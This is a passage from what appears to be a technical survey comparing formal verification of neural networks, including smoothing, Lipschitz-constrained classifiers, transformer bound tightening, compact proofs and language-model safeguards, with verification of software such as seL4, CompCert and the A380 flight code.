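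The method works for a network of any size, as long as it is practical to run the network thousands of times. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) showed how to apply it to an existing classifier without retraining, by first passing each noisy copy through a second network that removes the noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) did this with two publicly available networks, a noise remover with 552 million parameters and a classifier, BEiT, with 305 million, which together have over six times as many parameters as VGG-16. The team used 10,000 noisy copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet images.

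| Radius | Cohen and colleagues (2019): accuracy / certified | Carlini and colleagues (2022): accuracy / certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 / 49 | 82.8 / 71.1 |
| 1 | 57 / 37 | 77.1 / 54.3 |
| 2 | 57 / 19 | 60.0 / 29.5 |
| 3 | 44 / 12 | 60.0 / 13.1 |

At radius 1, the 2022 result is more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4 per cent, but it takes more computing time than LipNeXt, which needs only one pass. For small CIFAR-10 images, Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each image and processed 825 copies a second, so each certificate took about two minutes.

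### Whether smoothing counts as formal verification

Many researchers distinguish randomized smoothing from formal verification because it is unsound, meaning its certificates can be false. Hu and colleagues say the error rate is usually below 0.1 per cent, but they consider even that unacceptable where security is critical. They also say that lowering it takes many more noisy copies of the image.

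Cohen and colleagues reply that users can make the probability of success as high as they like. When all 10,000 copies agree at σ = 0.5, cutting the accepted chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the radius only from 1.60 to 1.43. For images close to the limit, the same change could mean losing the certificate altogether.

A smoothing certificate covers every change within its radius, including the worst one, whereas conformal prediction leaves out some inputs. The certificate can fail by chance only if the program drew an unlucky sample of noise, and an attacker doesn't control that draw. The difference from LipNeXt is smaller than the words "probabilistic" and "certain" suggest, since the GloRo program was wrong on thousands of digits even though its method was deterministic. But smoothing also relies on a program and rounded arithmetic, so its statistical error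 adds to those risks.

Brau and colleagues show that the same theorem applies to both methods. The smoothed classifier's probabilities, expressed in standard deviations, have a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the original network. Averaging therefore gives the smoothed classifier the same kind of limit that LipNeXt builds into its layers.

### The cost in accuracy

BEiT on its own classifies 88.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. The best LipNeXt reaches 57.0 per cent, or 41.0 per cent when trained for radius 1. That is 32 to 48 points below a classifier from 2022, and the gap to the best unconstrained networks of 2025 and 2026 is presumably no smaller. Some of the gap to BEiT arises because BEiT was trained on far more images than LipNeXt. Smoothing reduces accuracy less, with Carlini and colleagues' system losing 6 points of ordinary accuracy at the lowest noise level and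 29 at the highest.

The gap is much narrower on easier tasks. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, classifies 92.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certifies 81.7 per cent at the smaller radius. An unconstrained classifier that Carlini and colleagues used reaches 97.9 per cent accuracy. More data would probably help further, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5 per cent to certified accuracy.

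The constraint also rules out attention, the central operation in transformers such as BEiT and today's language models. Attention multiplies parts of its input by one another, so no single L covers every input. For example, moving from 1 to 2 changes a number's square by 3, while moving from 100 to 101 changes it by 201. Researchers have designed substitutes with a known constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

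## Small transformers and language classifiers

Designers of certified image classifiers leave out attention, the operation that defines a transformer. Verifiers that analyse a finished network can handle attention, but their bounds on it are looser than their bounds on ReLU neurons. The two networks in the competition's main transformer benchmark have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many as the larger one.

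A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a list of numbers. From each list, an attention layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer multiplies its query by every token's key, entry by entry, and adds the products to get a score for each token. An operation known as softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the result is the weighted average of the values:

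```
score_j  = sum of (query × key_j)
weight_j = e^score_j / (e^score_1 + ... + e^score_K)
output   = weight_1 × value_1 + ... + weight_K × value_K
```

Here K is the number of tokens. For example, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Most transformers alternate attention layers with ordinary layers of neurons.

### Why attention loosens the bounds

An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both change with the input. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1. Linear bound propagation can replace their product with either of two planes that lie below it:

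```
x·y  ≥   x + y - 1
x·y  ≥  -x - y - 1
```

When x and y are both 0, the product is 0 but both planes give −1. If the ranges shrink to ±0.1, this gap falls from 1 to 0.01. Splitting can remove a ReLU neuron's gap completely, but a product of two varying quantities always has one, and halving the range of x only halves it. A single score may also add up dozens of products.

Softmax adds a second source of slack because every weight depends on every score. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 5, and each score may lie between 0 and 0.69, so e^score lies between 1 and 2. Each weight is then between 0.2 and 0.5. A verifier that bounds each weight separately can prove only that the output is at least 0.2 × (1 + 2 + 5) = 1.6. But the weights must add up to 1, so they can't all be 0.2, and the true minimum is 2.2.

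*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying transformers to these two operations and notes that the standard bounding planes for products may be too loose for real-world models.

### The competition's vision transformers

The α,β-CROWN team built the transformer benchmark and deliberately made both networks shallow and narrow. One has two layers and cuts each 32 by 32 pixel image into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. The team also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales each token by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which applies fixed constants after training.

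The networks classify 59.8 and 62.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with almost 98 per cent for a strong unconstrained classifier. The property requires the answer to stay the same when each of the 3,072 input values changes by up to 1/255, or one brightness step.

The team removed images for which an attack found a counterexample or which bound propagation could easily settle without splitting. They kept 100 of the remaining images for each network and allowed 100 seconds per instance. In the 2025 results reported by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 instances, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. The 75 instances that α,β-CROWN left open may or may not hold, since an attack can fail to find a counterexample that exists.

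α,β-CROWN did about as well on the CIFAR-100 classifiers, which have dozens of times as many parameters but no attention. It proved 100 of the 171 instances for which it found no counterexample, or 58 per cent, compared with 62.5 per cent for the transformers. The comparison is rough because the images and training methods differ.

The filtering also makes this benchmark poor at catching unsound tools, because it leaves few instances with a counterexample that another tool could find. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. It matters because Marabou's 2024 error occurred on small image transformers.

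Two other benchmarks in the competition have larger transformers but very few inputs. LinearizeNN has 203,000 parameters and four inputs. It combines a network that generates camera images with a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, so the inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers for the surroundings. The property requires the output to stay within a margin of a simple linear formula. Six of the seven tools settled all 60 instances in 2025. The cGAN benchmark, with up to 68 million parameters and five inputs, also includes vision transformers, but Kaulen and colleagues don't list their sizes separately from those of the convolutional networks.

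### Tighter bounds on products and softmax

Recent research has tried to reduce both sources of slack. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) improve the bounds on products in two ways. One method blends existing linear bounds in adjustable proportions. For example, any weighted average of the two planes described earlier also lies below x·y, so a verifier can choose the blend that best suits the property, much as α,β-CROWN adjusts its slopes. The other method bounds the product with quadratic expressions and then uses their tangents. Both methods verified many robustness instances that existing methods could not, and their bounds improved most on deeper networks.

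Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve the softmax part exactly. They show that the lowest output always occurs when every score is at one end of its range. For K tokens, that leaves 2ᴷ combinations to check. They then prove that K + 1 are enough. After sorting the tokens by value, the verifier sets the scores of the lowest-valued tokens to the top of their range and the rest to the bottom, and tries every possible dividing point. The earlier example needs four checks:

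| Tokens with the highest possible score | Output |
|---|---|
| None | (1 + 2 + 5) / 3 = 2.67 |
| Value 1 | (2×1 + 2 + 5) / 4 = 2.25 |
| Values 1 and 2 | (2×1 + 2×2 + 5) / 5 = 2.20 |
| All three | (2×1 + 2×2 + 2×5) / 6 = 2.67 |

No method that uses only the range of each score can give a better bound. To improve on it, a verifier must account for how the scores vary together. If the pixels that raise the second score always raise the third as well, the worst combination in the table cannot occur.

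Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested the method on transformers with a single attention layer. The table shows the share of images certified when every pixel may change by the stated amount, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Task | Change per pixel | Standard bound propagation | With exact softmax bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
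| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Items of clothing, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, full block | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The first three rows count only images that the network classifies correctly. The last two count all images, of which the networks classify 70.8 and 34.6 per cent correctly, respectively. A full block adds a layer of ordinary neurons after the attention layer. Assuming the usual matrix shapes, the block in these tests has about 8,000 weights, not counting the layers that read the image and produce the answer.

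Even at this scale, a smaller network is easier to certify. Halving the clothing classifier's width and number of attention heads raised its certified accuracy from 14.0 to 25.2 per cent, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 70.8 to 67.2 per cent. In tests on artificial attention problems, the share of cases the method certified fell from 18 per cent with 4 tokens to 0.7 per cent with 16 and zero with 32 or more.

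On one small attention block, the method certified 50.0 per cent of cases in a fraction of a second each, while α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound search certified 29.2 per cent with a limit of ten minutes per case. Rezazadeh and Davoodi acknowledge that they did not test deep transformers with layer normalisation. Their theorems also assume exact arithmetic, but the programs that produced these results round their calculations.

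### The safeNLP sentence classifiers

The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, avoids attention layers by verifying only the last part of a text classifier. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks, so a chatbot needs to recognise the question. One of the benchmark's two networks detects this question, and the other detects medical questions, where a chatbot's advice could do harm. The benchmark's designers suggest using such networks as filters in front of larger language systems.

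Kaulen and colleagues describe how the designers produce each property:

1. They take a sentence that the filter should recognise, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. They generate variants by changing characters and words, and use a language model to write paraphrases.
3. An encoder, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers.
4. They find the smallest box that contains all these lists.
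5. The property requires the classifier to give the right answer at every point in the box.

The classifier has 128 ReLU neurons and about 4,000 parameters. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances within the limit of 20 seconds each. It proved 433 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 647, or 60 per cent.

A counterexample here is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. If the encoder produced only two numbers, and three variants were encoded as (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3), the box would include the corner (0.4, 0.5), although no variant is near it. A box in 30 dimensions has over a billion corners, and nearly all of them must be far from any variant. The 647 violations therefore don't show that the filter misclassifies 647 questions.

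The 433 proofs cover only rewordings that the encoder places inside the box. A new paraphrase might land outside it, so the proofs don't show that the filter recognises every rewording of a question. The box might also contain a sentence with a different meaning, such as "Do you like robots?", and the property would then require a wrong answer.

Both problems arise because the proof leaves out the encoder, a transformer thousands of times larger than the classifier. To include it, a verifier would have to bound every attention layer, and someone would have to define which sentences count as rewordings of the original.

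### A proof of accuracy for a tiny transformer

Each robustness proof above covers a small region around one image. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy over all its possible inputs.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention layer with a single head, no feed-forward layers and 8,320 parameters. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so they could test the networks on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

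This task is completely specified, much like the C function `larger`. But the transformer has no obvious two-case proof, because its algorithm is spread over thousands of learned numbers. Gross and colleagues first had to work out that algorithm using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights produce its behaviour.

The attention score depends almost entirely on the number being read and rises by about 1.24 each time that number increases by 1. A number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by 1. The layer then copies the numbers into its output in proportion to their weights. If the input is 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets a weight of 3.44 / (3.44 + 3) = 0.53, which is more than the three 49s get together. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

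This knowledge shortened the proof in two stages. The first relies on attention taking a weighted average. If an input contains several different smaller numbers, their combined effect is therefore no worse than that of the worst one alone, so the program only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, such combinations. The program checks each with different numbers of copies, assuming the least favourable order.

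The second stage avoids trying every value of the third number. Numbers well below the largest receive very little attention, so the program groups them and assumes that the network copies the most harmful content any of them could provide. This shortens the proof further, but the assumption is often too pessimistic, so the program fails to certify many inputs that the network gets right.

| Proof | Estimated operations | Proved accuracy |
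|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, or 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers treated as a group | 2²¹, or 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input and loses less than 5 percentage points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. They also found that, for proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter when the network matched their simplified description more closely.

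The result also depends on how the program combines its worst cases. Suppose one part of a score equals 10y, another equals −10y, and y lies between 0 and 1. The sum is always 0, but adding the minimums of the two parts gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimum. Without this step, the last proof in the table certifies only 34.9 per cent.

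The proof method saves more computation as inputs get longer. For networks that read 20 numbers, the three-number proof certified an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes. Running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

These proofs have a different trusted base from those of the competition's tools. People prove once, for every network with this architecture, that a certain program computes a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. Running the program on particular weights then gives the bound for that network. The program must account for rounding.

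### Whether compact proofs can scale

Errors in the simplified description become harder to control as more parts of the network interact. Gross and colleagues replaced the attention scores with a simple pattern close to the real one. When they simplified each matrix behind the scores separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the maximum possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the resulting bound was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice. If so, a short proof for a deep network may have to rely on an argument about typical errors, which would not give a worst-case guarantee.

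They call it an open question whether the method can work on larger models, and say it depends largely on whether researchers can understand those models well enough. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations of networks, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

Verification might be extended to larger models with a crosscoder, a second network trained to express the original model's internal activity as a small number of features that people can interpret. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how these features could in principle lead to a compact proof of a model's performance. The features capture only part of what the original model does, so the proof would also have to bound the effect of everything they miss.

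### Complete language models

No sound proof discussed so far covers the weights of a complete language model. Rezazadeh and Davoodi review the guarantees available for such models and conclude that these guarantees apply to added safeguards, samples of prompts, tests or recorded actions, not to the network's worst-case behaviour.

Erase-and-Check guarantees that if a filter recognises a harmful request, it will still catch that request after an attacker adds up to a set number of tokens to the end. If the limit is 20 tokens, the method runs the filter on the full prompt, then with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to 20. One of these versions is the original request, so the filter catches it. The argument doesn't involve the model's weights, so it holds for a language model of any size.

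Other proofs involve all the weights but show only that a provider ran a particular language model correctly on a particular input. *Sable* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof of this kind, which an auditor can check against a published fingerprint of the weights. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint if the weights are public. The proof rules out the provider secretly substituting a cheaper model for the advertised one. It covers only one run and doesn't show that the answer is true or safe.

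*BEAVER* (2025) comes closest to verifying a property of a complete language model. It computes sound bounds on the probability that a model's response satisfies a requirement. Suppose a model must answer a prompt without saying "no". If it says "yes" and stops with probability 0.7, and begins with "no" with probability 0.2, then the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.7 and 0.8. Exploring the responses that make up the other 0.1 narrows this range, and the bounds are valid whenever the search stops.

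These limits cover many possible responses to one prompt, whereas a robustness proof concerns one answer over many inputs. The tool needs only the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token, so it never has to bound attention. The model's size affects how much computation each step takes but not how tight the limits are.

The length of the response is a bigger obstacle. Even if the most likely next token always had a probability of 0.9, the most likely response of 100 tokens would have a probability of only 0.003 per cent. A search that must follow complete responses would leave most of the probability unexplored. The tool therefore lets users ignore responses whose probability is below a tolerance they set. The search works better for requirements that a few early tokens can settle.

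*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) establishes a formal correspondence between transformers and weighted automata, which are simple machines that move between states and attach a number to each step. Computer scientists already have methods for proving properties of such machines, including tests of whether two of them behave identically. The paper also describes the computational obstacles to applying these methods to language models.

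## The cases side by side under each measure of size

The largest certified image classifier has 2 billion parameters, about 26,000 times as many as the larger of the competition's two small transformers. Yet one pass through the classifier is enough to certify an answer, while the best verifier left 75 of the 200 transformer instances unresolved. The table below gives the five facts needed for a fair comparison. The seL4 and CompCert rows describe the proofs as of 2009.

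| Case | Size | Property | Inputs covered | Effort | Trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C, 7,500 of them verified | Functional correctness | All, within the proof's assumptions | 11 person-years, 200,000 lines of proof | Isabelle, compiler, assembly, start-up code, hardware |
| CompCert | About 5,900 lines of Rocq functions | Functional correctness | Every program that it compiles and that has no run-time errors | 3 person-years, 42,000 lines including the compiler | Rocq, the OCaml tools, unverified first and last stages |
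| Airbus A380 flight control, checked by Astrée | 1 million lines of C | Absence of run-time errors | All, within ranges that engineers supplied | 14 hours of computing, plus hints and tool development | Astrée, the input ranges, simplified external functions |
| ACAS Xu | 45 networks of 13,000 parameters | Region properties | About 1 part in 5,000 for most networks | Ten hand-written properties, then at most 116 seconds per instance in 2025 | The verifier and its arithmetic |
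| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | Local robustness | Images very close to 17 photographs | About 20 minutes allowed per instance | The verifier and its arithmetic |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion parameters | Global limit on how fast scores change | All images for the limit, and a small ball around 41.2% of test images for correct, robust answers | Training on eight processors, then one pass per image | Training and certification code, low-precision arithmetic |
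| Competition transformers | 68,000 and 76,000 parameters | Local robustness | Images within one brightness step of 125 photographs | At most 100 seconds per instance | The verifier and its arithmetic |

### How the order changes

In the next table, rank 1 goes to the largest object, the most varying inputs, the strongest kind of property or the most human effort. Equal ranks are ties.

| Case | Stored size | Inputs that vary | Kind of property | Human effort |
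|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 1 | 4 | 3 | No figure |
| VGG-16 | 2 | 4 | 5 | No figure |
| A380 software | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| ACAS Xu, all 45 networks | 4 | 7 | 4 | No figure |
| Larger competition transformer | 5 | 6 | 5 | No figure |
| seL4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CompCert | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Counting lines and parameters puts the cases in the same order as counting bytes, so the first column covers both measures. The two smallest cases have the strongest verified properties and took the most human effort.

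The three software cases tie for largest by number of inputs because that number isn't fixed for any of them. A kernel receives system calls for as long as it runs, a compiler accepts source files of any length, and flight-control software reads its sensors on every cycle. Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, which helps explain why tools can prove region properties of these networks.

In the ranking by kind of property, the A380 software comes last because absence of run-time errors is the narrowest kind. Its proof covers nearly every input, however, so a ranking by coverage would place it with seL4 and CompCert. LipNeXt's third place overstates the strength of its result, because its global property is easy to satisfy.

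Human effort is the hardest column to fill, because publications on networks report machine time, and the years researchers spent on verifiers are shared across all networks. The A380's third place also leaves out the development of Astrée, which took a team two years before the first Airbus result. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes this as a shift of effort from the user to the designer of the analysis. CompCert shows the same shift. Its proof took years, but an avionics programmer who compiles with it needs no proof effort.

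### Bytes

Programs and networks are both stored as files, so we could compare them in bytes. VGG-16's 138 million parameters take 552 MB at 32 bits each. If an average line of C has 30 characters, seL4's source takes about 260 KB, so VGG-16 is about 2,100 times as large. The larger transformer takes 304 KB, slightly more than seL4's source.

Storage is an imperfect measure of size because the same behaviour can take up very different amounts of it. The ACAS Xu networks take up less than 3 MB and give nearly the same advice as the table of more than 2 GB that they replaced. Storage also depends on the number format. Kaulen and colleagues describe a traffic-sign classifier in which 1,772,896 of the 1,775,264 parameters can only be +1 or −1. Each of these needs only one bit, so the network fits into about 231 KB, less than the kernel's source. With 32 bits per parameter it would take 7.1 MB.

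A stricter measure of size would be the length of the shortest file from which a computer could rebuild the object. The artificial TLL networks would be smaller by this measure, because their 67 million parameters are mostly zeros. But no program can find the shortest file for every object. A network with random weights would also rank among the largest objects, even though there would be little reason to verify it.

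### Networks written as C programs

Engineers can also write a network in C and count its lines, but the count depends mostly on how they format the weights. A few nested loops multiply matrices of any size, and the weights sit in an array. VGG-16 would have over 138 million lines with one weight per line, but fewer lines than the kernel with all its weights on one line.

Networks written in C allow a more useful test, because the tools that verify ordinary programs can read them. *NeuroCodeBench* (2023) reports results for six verifiers that had done well in the software competition, each with 15 minutes of processor time per task. All six had a high ratio of wrong answers to correct ones, probably in part because their support for C's mathematical library is incomplete. About half of the unanswered tasks were timeouts on the larger networks.

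*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes a larger version of this benchmark that separates parts of networks from whole ones. On single layers, the verifiers gave a correct answer 42 per cent of the time on average and a wrong one 4 per cent of the time. On single activation functions, such as ReLU, they were correct 25 per cent of the time and wrong 16 per cent. They solved fewer than 10 per cent of the tasks on whole networks, and networks with 64 to 512 neurons were at the limit of what they could handle.

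Specialised verifiers, by contrast, settle questions about VGG-16, which has 13.6 million neurons. They exploit the regular structure of networks, and many assume exact arithmetic, while a C verifier has to account for rounding. The size limit therefore depends heavily on the tool and on how faithfully it models the computer, so the results don't show that a 512-neuron network is as complex as the largest C program that C verifiers can handle.

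### The number of cases

A program branches at each `if`, and a ReLU network branches at each neuron. We could therefore count a program's possible paths and a network's possible on/off patterns. VGG-16 has up to 2 to the power of 13.6 million patterns, which seems to put it far beyond any program. But consider this loop:

```
while (1) {
    if (read_sensor() > limit) alarm = 1; else alarm = 0; }
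```

Each pass doubles the number of possible paths. In under four hours at a thousand passes a second, the loop has more paths than VGG-16 has patterns. Yet the proof that `alarm` is always 0 or 1 after the first pass takes two cases. The number of paths measures the work of checking each one separately, which a good proof avoids.

The count for networks is also far too high, because most patterns can't occur. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space. If there are n neurons and d inputs, the boundaries divide the space into at most this many pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n:

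```
C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,d)
```

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 50 neurons in its first layer, so that layer can divide the input space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. The simple count gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Later layers divide the pieces further, but the small number of inputs still restricts which combinations of active and inactive neurons are possible.

The number of neurons that a tool cannot settle in advance is a better measure. Urban and Miné report that the running time of one verifier, MIPVerify, followed this number closely, not the total number of neurons. The nearest counterpart for a program may be the number of alarms that a static analyser raises on its first run, which was 467 for the Airbus control program of about 200,000 lines. Both numbers depend on how loose the tool's approximations are and change when someone improves the tool, so neither is a property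 of the network or program alone.

### The length of the specification

A longer specification might indicate a more demanding proof. seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines, and CompCert's definition of its source language had 1,100 lines in 2009. ACAS Xu's property 3 fits on three lines, and the A380 proof needs little specification beyond the C standard and the input ranges.

VGG-16 does not fit this order. Its robustness property takes one sentence in English, but a verifier must be given a lower and an upper limit for each of 150,528 inputs, and a comparison between the correct category and each of the 999 others. Written one per line, these limits and comparisons would be over 60 times as long as seL4's abstract specification. But a short program can generate them all from a photograph and the largest change allowed to each input, whereas people had to decide on each line of seL4's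 specification and readers have to check it. The amount that people must decide and read is therefore a more useful measure than the length of the file.

Even that says little about how hard the proof will be. Klein and colleagues point out that Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state but took centuries to prove, and that a program can encode such a problem:

```
for all whole numbers a, b, c ≥ 1 and n ≥ 3:
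    if aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, crash
```

The specification is that the program never crashes. With numbers of unlimited size, verifying this one line means proving the theorem.

A long specification also makes a proof harder to rely on, because an error in it can go unnoticed. Klein and colleagues recommend proving shorter, more standard properties of the specification, as the seL4 team did with integrity and confidentiality. Robustness properties are already short, so their usual weakness is requiring too little.

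### The share of inputs covered

The competition's transformers classify images with 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. A robustness proof lets every value move by up to 1/255 in either direction, so it covers a box at most 2/255 wide in each dimension. As a share of all possible inputs, this is at most:

```
(2/255)³⁰⁷² = 10^(3072 × log₁₀(2/255))
            = 10^(3072 × (−2.1055))
            ≈ 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸
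```

The best verifier proved 125 such properties in 2025, which together cover at most a fraction of about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁶ of the inputs. seL4's theorem covers every input within its assumptions.

The same proof can also be measured by the number of images it covers. Each value in a stored image has one of 256 brightness levels, and the property allows up to three of them, so one proof covers as many as 3³⁰⁷² images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶. That is still a tiny fraction of all possible images. The proof of the C function `larger` covers all its inputs, but there are only about 10¹⁹ of them.

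Volume can also rank two robustness proofs misleadingly. At 36/255, the smaller of the two radii that Hu and colleagues use for LipNeXt, a certificate for an image of the same size covers a ball that fills at most about 10⁻⁶⁰⁷⁸ of the input space. That is almost 400 orders of magnitude more than the box fills. Yet the ball leaves out an image that the box includes, the one in which every value rises by one brightness step.

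### Measuring over realistic inputs

These shares greatly understate the value of the proofs, because almost all of the input space is visual noise. A better measure would be the probability that an input from real use falls in the region the proof covers.

The probability that a new input falls within the box covered by a proof may still be very small when the proof is about one photograph. Suppose a camera photographs the same scene twice, and each of the 3,072 values has a 99.9 per cent chance of changing by no more than one step. If the changes are independent, all the values stay within the box only 4.6 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per value, the chance falls to about 4 in 10¹⁴.

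A more useful question is how often a new photograph would receive its own certificate. Certified accuracy estimates this from test images, and LipNeXt's is 41.2 per cent. This statistical estimate holds only if future photographs resemble the test images. The 125 proofs out of 200 for the transformers can't serve as such an estimate, because the benchmark's designers removed the images that were easy to prove or easy to attack.

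To prove something about all realistic inputs, we would first need to define them exactly. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes ordinary verification as M ⊨ P, meaning that the system M satisfies the property P, and explains that engineers also specify the environment, E, for many systems. The environment for seL4 is easy to describe because user programs may make any system call in any order and write anything to memory they can access. The proof covers even behaviour that no sensible program would show.

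Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that anyone could list all the features of rush-hour traffic relevant to a self-driving car. They argue that a deliberately broad description would make the verifier report too many failures that could never happen on a road. An image classifier has the same difficulty, since a property that covered every possible image would include noise that has no correct label.

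Some benchmarks define realistic inputs with a second network. In one that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a generator learns to produce slanted handwritten digits. The property requires a classifier to read every version the generator produces near a typical slant. The proof covers a range of plausible distortions and excludes arbitrary pixel changes, but the generator becomes part of the trusted base. If the generator never produces a kind of slant that occurs in real handwriting, the proof does not cover that kind.

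### Larger objects, narrower properties

In both fields, the properties proved about the largest systems tend to be the narrowest. The A380 software has over 130 times as many lines as the verified part of seL4, but its proof rules out only run-time errors. VGG-16 has over 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but its proofs cover only images close to particular photographs, while the ACAS Xu properties cover the network's advice across a range of flight situations.

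These pairs also differ in their tools and designers, so they can't show that size alone limits verification to a narrower property. Urban and Miné report a comparison that uses a single tool, Libra, which checks whether a network's answer depends on inputs that should not matter, such as a person's race or sex. Libra could take a few days to check the full input space of a network with 20 hidden neurons, but it took only about three hours to check a fraction of the input space of a network with 1,280. Covering more inputs therefore added more to the running time than having 64 times as many neurons.

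Three kinds of case depart from the pattern:

- The largest TLL networks have 67 million parameters, and their properties cover the whole input square, but they have only two inputs.
- LipNeXt is the largest object here and has a global property, which its designers achieved at a large cost in accuracy.
- The small transformers have narrow properties even though they are small, because attention makes the bounds loose.

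The pattern therefore describes the limit of what researchers have achieved so far, and many objects fall well short of it. That limit is also changing, as seL4 has grown since 2009 while its team proved more properties of it, and AI agents produced a deeper proof of the similarly sized xv6 kernel in 102 days.

Software engineers can also avoid part of the trade-off by combining proofs, so that they prove a narrow property of a whole large program and deeper properties of its most important parts. Urban and Miné describe several tools that avionics engineers use, or may use, on the same code. Astrée shows that the whole program has no run-time errors, the condition that CompCert's theorem requires. CompCert then carries the results about the source code over to the machine code. Frama-C checks individual C functions against contracts that programmers write. Its automatic solvers complete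 95 per cent of the proof steps, and it relies on Astrée to rule out invalid pointers and overflows.

Neural networks have no equally general method for verifying parts separately. Unlike a C function, a layer has no purpose of its own that an engineer could write down as a contract. Seshia and colleagues noted that systems combining learned and ordinary components also lacked a theory for combining proofs about the parts into a proof about the whole.

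### Earlier comparisons of the two fields

Software researchers usually compare proofs by counting lines. *The seL4 microkernel verification* (Klein, 2014) puts seL4 and CompCert on one chart with the proofs of the four-colour theorem and the odd-order theorem. Such a chart can't include neural networks, because a verifier usually produces no proof text to count. *QED at Large* (2020) surveys the engineering of verified software but doesn't cover neural network verification.

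*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an early AI safety paper, cited seL4 as evidence of how far verification had advanced and argued that it should be possible to verify the designs of AI systems too. It suggested building these systems from components whose separate guarantees combine into a guarantee for the whole.

Seshia and colleagues compared the two kinds of problem in more detail, but by structure, not size. Verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and they argued that learning makes all three harder to write down. Their one figure for size, "thousands of parameters", was already far too low, since VGG-16 was in wide use. Their argument about specifications has held up better. They proposed stating requirements for the whole system, such as a car keeping a minimum distance from other objects, instead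 of trying to specify what counts as a pedestrian in an image. Bak and Tran later checked ACAS Xu against a requirement of this kind, that the aircraft must not collide, and found that the early networks violated it.

Urban and Miné made the most direct comparison. They reviewed the network verification methods available in 2021, taking avionics software verification as the standard that machine learning should meet. The software analyser Astrée could analyse a few million lines of C with very few false alarms. Network methods that always reach an answer, given enough time, generally took several hours on networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons. Methods that may not reach an answer were faster, and the largest network they list for these had 967,000 neurons.

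The figure of several hours is out of date for networks with a few hundred neurons. In 2025, three tools settled every ACAS Xu instance, taking at most 116 seconds on each.

Urban and Miné cite tests on VGG-16 and a similar network in which the size of the input region affected verification time more than the size of the network did. The 2025 competition results mostly fit this explanation of what makes verification slow, with the logic puzzles as the main exception.

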